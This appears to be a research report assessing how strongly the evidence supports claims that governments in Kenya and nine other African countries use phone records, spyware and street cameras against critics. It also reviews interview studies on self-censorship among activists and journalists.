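Safaricom denies the allegation. Its lawyers wrote to Amnesty that the company shares data only lawfully and that its systems "are not designed to track the live location of any subscriber". They did not say whether Safaricom had investigated the claims. The company had given a firmer assurance in October 2024, when it said it shared no customer data "unless explicitly required of us via a court order", according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Safaricom denies claims of colluding with police to breach customer privacy*. The lawyers' later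 letter also allowed for "other clearly defined circumstances permitted by law", which could include disclosures that no judge has approved.

Murkomen, the interior minister, told Amnesty that the government does not sanction harassment or violence and that officers who break the law bear individual responsibility. The National Intelligence Service said it was aware of the allegations and would advise the relevant authorities. Neither reply, as Amnesty quotes it, mentions phone data.

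#### The newspaper investigation

Safaricom gave its October 2024 assurance in response to an investigation by the newspaper Daily Nation. Police officers and Safaricom employees told its reporters that police could readily get call records without a court order. The newspaper also found that a British company, Neural Technologies, had built software that gave the security services almost instant access to the records. A paramilitary officer said that teams find someone by using phone masts to place the person's phone within a certain radius, then using a separate sensor to get within about ten metres of it.

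The officer's account may not contradict Safaricom's statement about live location, because police can use mast records to follow a phone even if nobody designed the system for that.

All the disappearances the newspaper examined in detail happened before the protests. Two South Sudanese activists vanished in Nairobi in 2017, and a terrorism suspect, Trevor Ndwiga, vanished in 2021. Safaricom certified two conflicting sets of records for Ndwiga's phone over the same period, one showing him on the way to the Somali border and the other in Nairobi. The police officers who handle data requests at Safaricom also produce the records when courts investigate their own colleagues, which makes the records less reliable as evidence against the police.

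On the Gen Z protests, the reporters wrote only that their findings raised "concerns about possible usage" of phone records in abductions. The Eastleigh Voice turned this into an allegation that police had been tracking people with phone data, "particularly during the Gen Z protests".

### Call records in court

The trial of David Mokaya, a student at Moi University, produced better evidence. Prosecutors charged him with publishing false information over a November 2024 post about a funeral procession for President Ruto. On 14 November, two weeks after Safaricom's assurance about court orders, the Directorate of Criminal Investigations (DCI) requested call records for four numbers linked to him. Safaricom supplied a month of records without a court order, according to testimony reported in News Trends' *Safaricom Admits to Releasing Student’s Data Without Court Order, Court Hears*.

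News Trends identifies the witness as a member of Safaricom's security department, while Amnesty describes the witness as a police officer stationed at the company. Daily Nation's *Safaricom gave student’s data to police without court orders* reports that a DCI chief inspector also testified that Safaricom had provided Mokaya's details, so the evidence of the disclosure does not depend on this witness alone.

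A magistrate acquitted Mokaya on 19 February 2026 because no direct evidence linked him to the offence. She also criticised the police for obtaining evidence from Safaricom without court orders, the Daily Nation reported. Tech-ish (2026) noted that showing a post passed through someone's device does not prove who wrote it.

Mokaya then asked the High Court to protect his call, location and subscriber data, according to Citizen Digital's *Court bars DCI from transferring personal data of student acquitted*. The judge issued an interim order forbidding Safaricom to disclose the data without Mokaya's consent, a court order or an express provision of written law, according to Law and Power Kenya's *High Court restrains Safaricom from sharing David Mokaya’s data without authority*. The last exception is close to what Safaricom's lawyers told Amnesty, so the order leaves open whether police can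 get such data without a judge's approval.

The Mokaya case shows that Safaricom has at least once given police a government critic's records without a court order. A specialist quoted in The Standard's *Ndiang'ui's case exposes unlawful tracking of citizens by police* said that suspicious online activity commonly prompts investigators to request call data. But Mokaya's case was a criminal prosecution, and it does not show that Safaricom's data led to any of the abductions.

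#### Ojwang and the missing records

Albert Ojwang's case shows that it can be hard to establish how police traced someone. In June 2025 police linked Ojwang, 31, to a post alleging corruption by a senior officer. They arrested him in Homa Bay and drove him 350 km to Nairobi, where he died after a night in a cell. Pathologists found head injuries and signs of neck compression and ruled out the police's claim of suicide. According to Tech-ish, Safaricom and the communications regulator both denied providing data that police might have used to trace him.

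The Business and Human Rights Centre reported that the police watchdog, the Independent Policing Oversight Authority, later went to court to obtain Safaricom's records on 17 phone numbers for 4 to 8 June. Phone records can help police find people and can also incriminate officers, but only if the operator still has them.

In December 2026, Safaricom told the High Court that it keeps call data for only 90 days. *Safaricom Says Old Call Records Are Gone* (Diarra, 2026) reported that this limits the evidence in another abduction case, Mutava's, which is due for a hearing in January. If this is true, a family has three months to persuade a court to preserve the records. However, the Daily Nation reported in 2024 that Safaricom had sometimes told courts it no longer held old data when it did.

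### Phones in police custody

The strongest technical evidence comes from phones that police seized and later returned. On 2 May 2025, police arrested four film-makers over *Blood Parliament*, although the BBC said they had not worked on it. Police released them without charge the next day but kept their devices until 10 July, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *'Blood Parliament': Police allegedly installed spyware on filmmakers' devices* (2025).

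CPJ's *Spyware installed on Kenyan filmmakers’ phones in police custody* (2025) reports that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had installed FlexiSPY, a commercial spyware program, on two of the phones on or around 21 May. FlexiSPY can monitor calls, text messages and the user's location. Citizen Digital's *Filmmaker behind 'Blood Parliament' claims state surveillance via hacked phone* reports that one of the film-makers, Nicholas Wambugu, has accused in court filings state agents of tampering with his phone to monitor his private communications.

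The DCI denied installing the spyware (Olage, 2025, *DCI Denies Installing Spyware on Filmmakers’ Devices Linked to BBC Documentary*). The forensic evidence shows when the spyware was installed but not who installed it. Police had the phones for more than two months around that date, so the most plausible culprit is an officer or someone working with the police.

Police also broke into the phone of Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027. DCI officers arrested him at home on 19 July 2025 and seized several devices. When he got them back on 4 September, his Samsung phone opened without a password, though he says he never gave police the code. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) found traces on the phone, from about 20 and 21 July, of an extraction tool made by the Israeli company Cellebrite. The tool could have copied everything on the phone, including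 messages, files and passwords. Cellebrite did not respond to questions from the Business and Human Rights Centre.

In both cases, police already had the owner in custody when they took the phone. The forensic findings therefore don't show how police locate people, although spyware on a returned phone could help them do so later. Copying a phone also exposes everyone who has written to its owner.

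### Which cases involve cameras

| Episode | Tool | Reply from the authorities or company | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to activists, 2024 | Messages and phone calls | The government said it does not sanction harassment | Reported by witnesses |
| Smear campaigns on X | Coordinated accounts | The government said it does not sanction harassment | Coordination documented by records, government payment reported by a witness |
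| Disappearances, 2024 | Unknown | Ruto admitted "extrajudicial actions" | State role partly acknowledged, electronic tracking inferred |
| Routine police access to call data | Safaricom's records | Safaricom denied it | Reported by witnesses |
| David Mokaya, 2024 | Call records | Safaricom declined to discuss the testimony | Acknowledged in court |
| Tracing of Albert Ojwang, 2025 | Unknown, possibly phone data | Safaricom and the regulator denied supplying data | Inferred |
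| Film-makers' phones, 2025 | Spyware | The DCI denied installing it | Spyware documented by forensics, police role inferred |
| Boniface Mwangi's phone, 2025 | Phone extraction | Cellebrite did not respond | Documented by forensics |
| Cameras at the Nairobi protests | Street cameras, possibly facial recognition | Safaricom said the system was for national security and emergencies | Cameras acknowledged, use against protesters feared |

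The best-supported cases all involve phones. Neither Amnesty's chapters on surveillance and enforced disappearances nor the Daily Nation's investigation names anyone whom police identified with a camera. Amnesty campaigns for a worldwide ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, so it would have had good reason to publicise such a case if it had found one. It calls on Kenya to stop using the technology in central Nairobi because it considers facial recognition incompatible with human rights law.

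The cameras may not have been able to recognise protesters. Amnesty says central Nairobi has facial recognition cameras, citing an article in The Conversation, but Safaricom's description of the system mentions only CCTV and live footage. Murkomen also said that the existing cameras cannot identify people, though he was arguing for new ones and so had a reason to play down the old ones.

Police also had little need for facial recognition to find the people who disappeared. According to Amnesty, the abductors mostly targeted outspoken protesters with large online followings, whose names and faces were already public. Police still had to locate them, and phone records are usually better for that than cameras, which show people only while they are in view. On 7 July 2025, police sealed off central Nairobi, so most protesters gathered in outlying towns, away from the areas with the most cameras.

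Prosecutors asked a court for access to the phones and social media accounts of 14 people arrested at a protest in December 2024, seeking evidence against them, but the court refused. Protesters had themselves posted many pictures of the demonstrations, which investigators could study without using a street camera.

Phone surveillance is also easier to prove, because Mwangi could give his phone to a laboratory and Mokaya's lawyers could question the officers who had obtained his records. The lack of named camera cases is a reason to doubt that cameras played a large part in the crackdown, but police may still have used them.

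The Kenyan cases show that police misused phone data and probably planted spyware, which makes it more plausible that they would misuse cameras too. But the cases do not support the 2026 report's claim that governments use camera networks against their critics, and banning facial recognition would not have protected Mokaya, Mwangi or the film-makers.

Cameras could matter much more if the government carries out its June 2026 plan to match street footage with national identity photographs. A student who leaves her phone at home and never posts about politics is hard to trace through Safaricom's records, but under that plan police could identify her from her face in the crowd.

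## Case reports from the other nine countries

There is less evidence about cameras in the other nine countries than in Uganda. Wakabi and the institute's release single out Zimbabwe and Mozambique as places where the authorities may have used cameras to target their opponents. In the other seven, researchers have mostly documented what governments bought. Several of the nine countries have well-supported cases of spyware or phone tapping, but none of the reports names an activist or journalist whom police found through a street camera.

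### Zimbabwe

In 2018 the Zimbabwean government agreed with CloudWalk, a company from Guangzhou, China, to set up a national facial recognition programme. News reports at the time said CloudWalk would receive images of Zimbabweans and use them to make its software more accurate on dark skin. Better accuracy would mean fewer false matches for innocent Zimbabweans, but it would also make it easier for police to recognise protesters. Press reports linked a second Chinese supplier, Hikvision, to a pilot in the eastern city of Mutare.

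These agreements show that the government wanted facial recognition, but not how many cameras can match faces today or whose photographs are on the watchlist. Wakabi told CIVICUS that the authorities use the technology to identify protesters, but no named case yet supports the claim, and Inter Press Service reports only that critics fear such use.

Zimbabwean prosecutors have taken many activists to court, so better evidence could still emerge. A police statement explaining how officers recognised a defendant, or a camera still in the case file, would raise the claim by at least one grade. For now, the claim remains feared or inferred. The fear still matters for the chilling effect, and researchers have interviewed Zimbabwean activists about it.

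### Mozambique and the placement of cameras

The claim that smart cameras in Mozambique stand where political opposition is concentrated should be easier to check, because it is about location. Wakabi's "reportedly" suggests that the researchers relied at least partly on other people's accounts and did not map every camera themselves. Neither he nor the release names the neighbourhoods, gives the number of cameras or explains how anyone measured opposition support.

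An earlier camera project did have a connection with spying. In 2016 the newspaper *Canal de Moçambique* reported that the government had begun installing 450 cameras in Maputo, the capital, and neighbouring Matola. They were part of a programme for intercepting information that reportedly included plans to tap the public's phones. Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016) relays the newspaper's account that the government gave the work, without seeking competing bids, to a company owned by a son of the former president, Armando Guebuza, and that the company subcontracted it to ZTE. It also cites a report in another newspaper, *@Verdade*, that ZTE had built the interception system for about $140 million. If the cameras and the interception system were part of one security programme, the cameras were probably not just for traffic.

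It is unclear whether those cameras ever worked. For *Como fortalecer a segurança pública em Moçambique* (2022), Franze, Maloa and Maloa interviewed ten police officers on duty in Maputo and Matola in late 2019. One inspector said that police would already have brought kidnappings under control if the city had working cameras. Another officer thought that cameras would have helped identify the killers of Gilles Cistac, a constitutional law professor shot outside a Maputo café in 2015.

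The 450 cameras may never have been finished, or they may have broken down by 2019. They may instead have sent their pictures to a security agency that did not share them with ordinary police stations, which would be more worrying. The smart cameras in the 2026 report could be a later installation.

#### Whether crime could explain the locations

Mozambique's government has a real reason to want cameras in these cities. Franze and colleagues cite police records of 11 kidnappings for money in Maputo and Matola in 2012 and 37 in 2013. They name Maputo, Matola, Beira, Quelimane and Nampula as the main cities with a violent crime problem. Opposition parties have run the city councils of Beira, Quelimane and Nampula, and have many supporters in Maputo and Matola. A government that chose cities purely by their crime rates would still put cameras in opposition strongholds.

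The same thing can happen within a city, as an invented example shows. A city has 100 neighbourhoods, of which 40 have high crime. The opposition is strong in 30 of those 40 and in 15 of the other 60. The police put cameras in every high-crime neighbourhood and nowhere else. The shares of neighbourhoods with cameras are then

opposition areas: 30 ÷ 45 ≈ 67%

other areas: 10 ÷ 55 ≈ 18%.

Opposition areas could be nearly four times as likely to have cameras even if the police never looked at an election result. To rule out that possibility in Mozambique, researchers would have to compare neighbourhoods with similar crime and traffic but different voting patterns. If the opposition's neighbourhoods still had more cameras, political targeting would be a much better explanation. Knowing what each camera faces would also help, because a camera pointed at a party office is harder to explain by crime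 or traffic than one above a junction.

Traffic enforcement is another possible explanation. In 2016 the Maputo city council was seeking bids for cameras at junctions and along roads to catch drivers who sped, ran red lights or used their phones. Franze and colleagues write that this project did not go ahead. In June 2026 the national government revived the idea in a new road code. Xinhua's *Mozambique moves to introduce points-based driver's licenses and road surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that these cameras will be exclusively for traffic, but the authorities have not announced a budget or a timetable. Protesters also march on main roads, so the traffic-only promise will protect them only if the code forbids police from using the images for anything else.

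#### How the authorities pursue critics

Unrest followed Mozambique's disputed election in October 2024. allAfrica's *Mozambique Police Accused of Using Spy Networks to Pursue Government Critics* (2026) introduces an investigation by Radio France Internationale and Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists. Civil society groups accuse the security forces of abductions and killings, and the investigation focuses on the National Criminal Investigation Service (Sernic). Spy networks can consist of informers rather than cameras, so the accusation that police used them does not by itself support the claim about placement.

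A prosecution in July 2025 gives the best indication of what investigators use. According to the Open University (2025), the charge against one man, Singano, rested partly on telephone conversations and on meetings in the Alto Maé district of Maputo. Another man, Sitoe, appeared to face charges only for WhatsApp posts that had supposedly recruited young people for violent demonstrations. Prosecutors could have learned of the conversations by tapping a phone, from a seized device or from someone who took part. They might have learned who arrived at the meetings from a camera or an informer.

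### Algeria after the Hirak

In April 2024 Algeria's interior minister, Brahim Merad, approved 5,592 new cameras for Algiers during a visit to the police command centre. The city already had 1,837, so the expansion would quadruple the network to 7,429, according to AlgeriaTech. ADF's figure of about 5,000 smart cameras for the whole country is therefore either out of date or limited to certain models. Merad also wanted similar systems in other large provinces.

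Officials said the existing cameras had improved traffic and shortened response times, though AlgeriaTech gives no measurements. It describes software that detects congestion, adjusts traffic signals and helps emergency vehicles get through, but does not mention facial recognition. In March 2026 Algeria's data protection authority required employers to tell people about workplace cameras and to keep the systems off the internet, but those rules do not cover police cameras in the street.

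The main concern is what would happen if the Hirak returned. This movement's huge weekly marches, which began in February 2019, forced President Abdelaziz Bouteflika to resign. Jouini warned that cameras could deter future protests. She also observed that systems introduced as smart city projects often became the security forces' primary tools, according to CMS. She did not tie any particular arrest to these systems.

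The Hirak marchers stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, returned in early 2021, and gave up within months as police blocked the streets and arrested people. Merad approved the camera expansion almost three years later, so the new cameras cannot be why the Hirak ended.

Cameras could still make it harder for a movement to start. The first fifty people to gather in a square are much more exposed than people in a march of hundreds of thousands, where each person runs little risk of arrest and police gain little by recognising one more face. Bencherif argued in Global Voices that facial recognition works at this early stage, because organisers who know that police have identified them may call off a protest before it begins.

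This argument is hard to test because there is little evidence of why a protest didn't happen. Bencherif's example combines face-matching with phone metadata, social media posts and analysis of people's contacts, so an organiser in his scenario might give up even in a city without cameras. Algerians who remember the arrests of 2021 also have a good reason to stay at home that is unrelated to cameras. The government acknowledges the cameras, but their use against protesters is only feared.

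### Egypt and Rwanda

Egypt is building a new capital in the desert outside Cairo, with more than 6,000 cameras from the American company Honeywell. Afef Abrougui describes the system in her chapter of Roberts and Mare's book. Honeywell said the software would monitor crowds, detect theft and pick out "suspicious people or objects". The command centre will also receive data from phone trackers, digital checkpoints and gates at public transport stations. Residents will use smart cards and apps to make payments, file complaints and unlock their doors, so the authorities could track people through the city even without facial recognition.

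ADF reports 6,000 smart cameras in all of Egypt, which suggests that its count covers only the new capital and not Cairo. A business website valued the systems at $31 million, or about $5,200 per camera, compared with $47,000 in Nigeria. The contract's total value is undisclosed, so the two per-camera figures may cover quite different equipment.

Egypt's government says its new cities will relieve congestion, provide housing and create jobs, but critics see a political purpose. Protesters who occupied Tahrir Square in central Cairo brought down President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and the writer Hossam el-Hamalawy argues that President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi wants to prevent another such uprising. He may be right, but moving the ministries into the desert would make one less likely even without cameras. Some buyers welcome the cameras. A software engineer with a flat in the new capital told Reuters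 that he trusted the government and expected them to reduce crime.

The Egyptian camera case that came closest to involving activists was in Sharm el-Sheikh during the 2022 UN climate summit. Human Rights Watch reported that taxis for attendees had cameras that recorded video and sound and sent both to a "security observatory". Attendees included campaigners, and a recorded conversation reveals much more than footage of a face in the street. The fear is that the recordings could be used against activists, but Abrougui mentions no one who suffered consequences from them.

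#### Spyware in Egypt

Egyptian protesters who stormed the headquarters of the State Security Investigations Service in 2011 found a June 2010 offer to sell the agency spyware called FinSpy for €287,000. The offer did not prove a purchase, but Citizen Lab later traced FinSpy to an Egyptian government body. In 2019 Amnesty International uncovered a phishing campaign that used fake messages to steal the passwords of human rights defenders, and estimated that it had several hundred targets.

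The best-documented target is Ahmed Eltantawy, a former Egyptian member of parliament. Citizen Lab and Google documented repeated attempts to infect his phone with Predator spyware between May and September 2023, after he announced that he would run for president. Some attempts used links in text and WhatsApp messages. Others worked through his Vodafone Egypt mobile connection and did not require him to click on anything. The attacker was most likely part of the state or working for it, because they could interfere with traffic on an Egyptian network and chose to target a challenger to the president.

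Egyptian authorities often need no spyware to find and arrest people for what they post online. In September 2021 police arrested Nagy Fawzy Ali Moawad and his nephew after they posted a satirical video about rising prices. The Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression, an Egyptian rights group, counted 300 arrests over social media posts between mid-2013 and early 2021.

#### Rwanda's denial

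Rwandan police run street and speed cameras in the capital, Kigali, and say they protect against crime and dangerous driving. There is no documented use of these cameras against critics. The country's best-known surveillance case concerns Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. In 2021 Amnesty's laboratory found traces of it on the phone of Carine Kanimba, who was campaigning for the release of her father, the government critic Paul Rusesabagina. Journalists also reported that Rwanda had selected more than 3,500 phone numbers as possible targets, though not every selected phone was necessarily infected.

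The foreign minister, Vincent Biruta, denied that Rwanda used Pegasus or had the technical capability to do so. The forensic evidence shows that someone spied on Kanimba, but the Rwandan government's role is inferred from her father's case and the list of numbers. Kanimba lived abroad, out of range of cameras in Kigali, and governments that worry most about critics in exile have little use for street cameras against them.

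### Zambia

Zambia completed a national surveillance command centre in 2022, along with 36 communication towers and a video network from ZTE. The project cost $210 million, which would rank Zambia's spending just below Kenya's $219 million. A $178.5 million loan from the China Development Bank would cover 85% of the cost.

ITWeb Africa's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* reports that Zambia's government had stopped other pending digital projects to avoid a debt crisis but made an exception for the cameras because they were 98% complete. The government said the cameras would help to curb crime, manage traffic and support the police. Sam Phiri and Kiss Abraham write in Roberts and Mare that President Hakainde Hichilema's party condemned the project in opposition, then finished it after winning the 2021 election. A system that one president buys to watch his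 opponents can thus pass to those opponents, who may also want to use it.

The most serious Zambian allegation comes from the 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation that also described the hacking of Bobi Wine's messages. Zambian security officials told the newspaper that Huawei technicians had helped the government get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who ran an opposition news site. Two technicians, working from the telecommunications regulator's offices, reportedly located the bloggers and stayed in contact with the police who went to arrest them. Huawei denied any hacking, but a ruling party spokesman told the newspaper that the company was helping the authorities combat opposition news sites.

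As in Uganda, officials described their own side's operation, and here a spokesman also confirmed part of it. But the technicians located the bloggers through their phones. The supplier was Huawei, not ZTE, and the camera network was still unfinished.

In 2020 Citizen Lab identified a system in Zambia from Circles, an Israeli company whose technology can locate phones and intercept calls without infecting the device. Citizen Lab could not establish which agency ran the system. In 2017 the government's Financial Intelligence Centre had bought $10 million of surveillance technology from another Israeli company, Cyberbit. When a member of parliament asked whether the centre was tapping citizens' phones, the technology minister, Felix Mutati, answered that the government was not aware of it, but his reply did not cover the police or the intelligence service.

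Phiri and Abraham also interviewed journalists. Thomas Zg'ambo, who founded the investigative website *Zambian Whistleblower*, was certain that someone had tried to monitor his communications. He sued a mobile operator, accusing it of helping the state spy on him, and police detained him for sedition a few weeks after he wrote about the case. Wilson Pondamali, whom the authorities detained under an earlier president, said he had no facts to show that anyone had followed him online. He suspected that police had fabricated the charges against him because they had found nothing.

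The opposition politician Fred M'membe accused Hichilema of having officers follow him, and said he had confronted some of them. If his account is true, the officers followed him on foot. There is no documented use of the Safe City cameras against Zambian critics.

### Nigeria

Nigeria may rank as the largest spender mostly because of one old contract. In 2008 the government hired ZTE to install thousands of cameras in Lagos and Abuja for $470 million, according to Nana Nwachukwu's chapter in Roberts and Mare. The 2026 report gives "over US$470 million" as Nigeria's total to date. If the two figures refer to the same purchase, most of the money bought equipment that predates modern facial recognition. Adding a 2019 contract with Huawei for border cameras, worth $113 million, would bring the total to $583 million.

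Many of the ZTE cameras have not worked for years, and Nigerian lawmakers have repeatedly demanded explanations. After the anti-corruption group SERAP sued, a Federal High Court judge ordered the government in 2023 to account for a $460 million Chinese loan for the failed Abuja network. Although the case is about wasted money, it may reveal more about the system than a privacy claim would, because the plaintiffs did not have to prove that a camera had filmed them.

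Broken cameras deter only people who believe they work, and newspapers have reported the cameras' failure so often that many Nigerian activists must know about it. Nigeria's spending on surveillance is therefore a poor measure of how closely police can watch a protest.

Recent protests involved a great deal of violence, but there is no documented case of the authorities using cameras to identify protesters. During the 2020 demonstrations against police brutality, soldiers fired on a crowd at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos. The toll company later gave a judicial panel camera footage that broke off that evening, so the cameras mattered mainly as a source of possible evidence against the state. The central bank also obtained a court order to freeze the accounts of 20 people linked to the protests, which required bank records rather than facial identification. In August 2024, during protests over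 the cost of living, police killed at least 24 people and the authorities detained more than 1,200, according to Amnesty International.

Reports of political spying in Nigeria concern phone surveillance. Two state governors reportedly bought Circles systems for $3.2 million and $4.9 million, installed them at their residences and used them against political opponents. Citizen Lab found that Nigeria was a likely Circles client, which supports the claim that the systems were bought but not the claim that they were used against opponents. Nwachukwu herself notes that few researchers have studied how surveillance technology works in practice in Nigeria. The figures for Nigeria and Zambia draw partly on the 2023 study by Roberts, who used public contracts, export licences and media reports. Such sources are good evidence of government purchases but rarely identify the people being watched.

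### Senegal and Mauritius

Senegal's cameras in Dakar are part of a wider digital programme called Smart Senegal. The 2026 report does not describe anyone harmed by the cameras, and there is no documented use of them against critics.

When supporters of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko protested in June 2023, the Senegalese government cut mobile internet access, a cruder way to hinder protests than camera surveillance. In 2025 the West African regional court ruled that the 2023 shutdowns had violated people's rights. The shutdowns reached a court and the cameras did not, partly because everyone with a phone notices a shutdown. Sonko's party won the presidency in 2024, so the cameras did not keep the opposition from power.

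Mauritius has a denser network, with about 4,000 Huawei cameras, or one for roughly every 315 people. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Mauritius among nine African countries with Chinese-backed smart city surveillance. The list omits seven of the 11 countries in the 2026 report, including Nigeria and Senegal, so researchers evidently disagree about which systems count. Opposition politicians and lawyers in Mauritius objected to the cameras' cost and secrecy, but their use against critics has not been documented there either.

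The political scandal began in October 2024, weeks before a general election, when an anonymous account published recordings of private phone calls by politicians, journalists and lawyers. The government said someone had manipulated the recordings with AI. It then ordered a block on social media until after the vote, reversed the order within about a day, and lost the election by a landslide. The recordings are strong evidence that someone was tapping phones, but they do not by themselves identify who. The surveillance seems to have angered voters more than it frightened them, which is easier in a country where people can safely vote a government out.

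### The nine countries compared

| Country | Tool | Target | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | Facial recognition | Government critics and protesters | Feared or inferred |
| Mozambique | Street cameras | Areas where the opposition is strong | Locations reported, purpose inferred |
| Mozambique | Phone calls and WhatsApp posts | Defendants in a 2025 prosecution | Documented in the charges, method of collection unknown |
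| Algeria | Street cameras | Future protesters | Cameras acknowledged, use against protesters feared |
| Egypt | Cameras in the new capital and in taxis | Residents and people attending the 2022 summit | Cameras documented, use against critics feared |
| Egypt | Predator spyware | Ahmed Eltantawy | Documented by forensics, state role inferred |
| Rwanda | Street cameras | No critics named | No use against critics documented |
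| Rwanda | Pegasus spyware | Carine Kanimba | Documented by forensics, state role inferred and denied |
| Zambia | Safe City cameras | No critics named | No use against critics documented |
| Zambia | Phone and Facebook access | Opposition bloggers | Reported by witnesses, partly acknowledged |
| Nigeria | Street cameras | No critics named | No use against critics documented |
| Nigeria | Phone interception | Opponents of two governors | Purchase supported by forensics, targets reported by the press |
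| Senegal | Street cameras | No critics named | No use against critics documented |
| Mauritius | Safe City cameras | No critics named | No use against critics documented |
| Mauritius | Phone tapping | Politicians, journalists and lawyers | Recordings leaked, state role inferred |

In four of the nine countries, the claim that cameras are used against critics rests only on fear or inference, and in the other five there is no specific claim. All the named victims had their phones or online accounts monitored. These countries therefore provide little support for Biometric Update's summary that governments "often" use the camera systems against opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters.

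Spyware is easier to detect than a camera match, but this probably explains only part of the difference. A government that wants cameras to frighten protesters has a reason to publicise the arrests they make possible, as Uganda's police did in November 2020. Prosecutors in countries such as Mozambique and Nigeria have also had to present evidence against protesters in court, and that evidence would sometimes include camera matches if police relied on them heavily. This reasoning does not apply to abductions, because the abductors want to conceal both the act and how they found the victim.

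## What interviews with activists and journalists show

Activists can become more cautious without proof that a camera has ever identified anyone, so the shortage of documented cases does not rule out a chilling effect. The most direct African evidence comes from two linked articles based on interviews with government critics in Uganda and Zimbabwe about how surveillance had changed their behaviour. The interviews leave little doubt that some critics hold back because they fear surveillance, but none of the Ugandans or Zimbabweans quoted mentions a street camera or facial recognition.

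### How the researchers worked

Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*. They chose people who had experienced, or strongly suspected, direct government surveillance online and in person. The interviewees described themselves as opposition party members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders or journalists, and many were well known in their countries.

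The interviewers asked people when they had realised they were under surveillance, what they had done differently since, and how knowing that someone else was under surveillance affected their behaviour. The researchers grouped the answers by theme but did not count how many people gave each one.

Three effects stood out. People censored themselves, avoided anyone they thought the state was watching, and lost so much trust in one another that they found it hard to organise. Murray and colleagues found these effects remarkably similar in the two countries.

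‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’ (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) covers only Zimbabwe. The researchers found their 12 interviewees through local networks of human rights defenders, and several other people declined or did not reply. Eleven had been targets of surveillance, and the other was a state security officer who explained how the surveillance worked. The researchers asked broad questions and also used court documents and press reports.

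Researchers who interviewed activists and journalists found that the Zimbabwean state relies heavily on informers, because labour is cheap there. Encryption does not protect a WhatsApp group if one of its members passes screenshots to the police. The researchers also argue that the chilling effect is a matter of degree, since few people either fall silent or carry on exactly as before.

The Zimbabwean interviews are almost certainly the same in both articles. Several quotations match word for word, and all five people who wrote the Zimbabwean article also worked on the other one. The two articles therefore draw on 44 interviews, not 56. One of the 44 was probably with the security officer, although Murray and colleagues describe all their interviewees as people who tried to hold the government to account.

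Neither article gives the dates of the interviews. Both appeared by July 2023, so the interviews took place before Uganda launched its number plate trackers that November.

### What people changed

Many interviewees had become careful about what they said. One Zimbabwean chose words that would give the authorities nothing to act on. Another wrote posts, deleted them and started again, and then also began censoring their organisation's statements. A Ugandan weighed each post against the risk of going back to prison. Another Ugandan still appeared on television but had softened their message, because the station's owners were afraid too. "Now I have to talk in parables," this person said. A Zimbabwean artist had turned down well-paid work that might have led to a clash with the authorities.

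Surveillance also drove away people's contacts, who may not have been watched themselves but had seen what happened to someone who was. Ugandans in particular said that others were afraid to be seen with them, and one said that even embassies kept contact to a minimum. After a Zimbabwean activist was abducted, companies stopped working with the activist's group and fewer people commented on its online pages.

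People inside organisations mainly feared informers. Three or four colleagues had told one Zimbabwean that someone had offered them money for information. This person now locked the office even to go to the toilet, and would not leave a cup of coffee in the kitchen for fear of poison. Another changed phone numbers frequently and ignored calls from private numbers. A third had withdrawn from relatives whose political loyalties were unclear, and said the stress had also strained the relationship with a partner.

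The title of the Zimbabwean article quotes a woman who said, "I started seeing shadows everywhere." She had been in a relationship with a man who turned out to be a state agent. He phoned before a demonstration to ask whether she was going. She told him she would be busy at home, but she went and saw him there.

There is less evidence about protests. The same woman said that activists had stopped organising big demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends, because a stranger might leak the plan. Stevens and colleagues write that people were reluctant to join protests, but nobody quoted in either article describes staying away from one. Several interviewees instead describe other people who had gone quiet or into hiding.

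This matters for the 2026 report because Wakabi, its co-editor, also co-wrote the article by Murray and colleagues. His earlier interviews support what he told CIVICUS about self-censorship much better than what he said about missed protests.

### Journalists

Journalists in several of the 11 countries report similar changes. The most detailed study, *Biometric Digital Identity Programs and Independent Journalism in Uganda* (Kakaire, Ssenabulya and Kimumwe, 2023), questioned 80 media workers, nearly half of them reporters, about the effects of the government's identity card and SIM card registration. At least half said they censored themselves, especially on sensitive investigations, because they feared state surveillance and interception. A third had trouble reaching sources, particularly whistleblowers. Some journalists had abandoned stories or stopped using their real names.

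A register of faces would let police identify people in camera footage, so fear of such a register is more directly related to camera surveillance than most other fears. But the journalists who censored themselves were mainly worried about the state intercepting their communications.

Kakaire and colleagues questioned 17 people in the central region, where more of the media are based, and seven in each of nine other regions. They call the sample representative but do not explain how they chose the participants. The African Centre for Media Excellence, which employed two of the three authors, wanted the findings for its campaigns on media freedom. The study is good evidence that self-censorship is widespread among Ugandan journalists, but the share who censor themselves could be well above or below half.

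Other research in Uganda points to different causes. Sobel Cohen and McIntyre (2020), in *The State of Press Freedom in Uganda*, found that journalists faced danger if they criticised the president or his inner circle. In The Conversation's *Why working as a journalist in Uganda is particularly tough*, journalists spoke of spies in almost every newsroom, as well as low pay and bribes. *Regulation, Self-censorship and Journalism Practice in Uganda* (2024) examines how media laws contribute to self-censorship. A reporter who drops a story about the army may have all of these reasons.

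The Reuters Institute's *How Ugandan reporters managed to cover the latest election* (2026) is based on interviews with six journalists about Uganda's January 2026 election. Godfrey Badebye, a freelance, said that reporters had covered a shooting in which people were allegedly killed, but that the story never came out. Caroline Marcah, a television and digital journalist, said that covering the opposition could lead to arrest, violence or the loss of a job, while reporters assigned to the ruling party faced fewer threats and sometimes received money.

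One of the six, the television reporter Kamana Ivan Walunyolo, changed his movements because of surveillance. A friend with intelligence contacts called to ask where he was and told him to stay there, because security forces were waiting on the route they expected him to take. After that, he avoided places where they might expect him. The journalists describe informants, soldiers and an internet shutdown, but no street cameras.

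In Kenya, Paradigm Initiative's *Devolved Impunity* (2025) links self-censorship among bloggers largely to the 2018 cybercrime law. A journalist named Owino told The Standard (*Kenyan journalists battle violence, digital monitoring in the line of duty*) that she had changed her phone several times because echoes and interruptions during calls made her suspect someone was listening.

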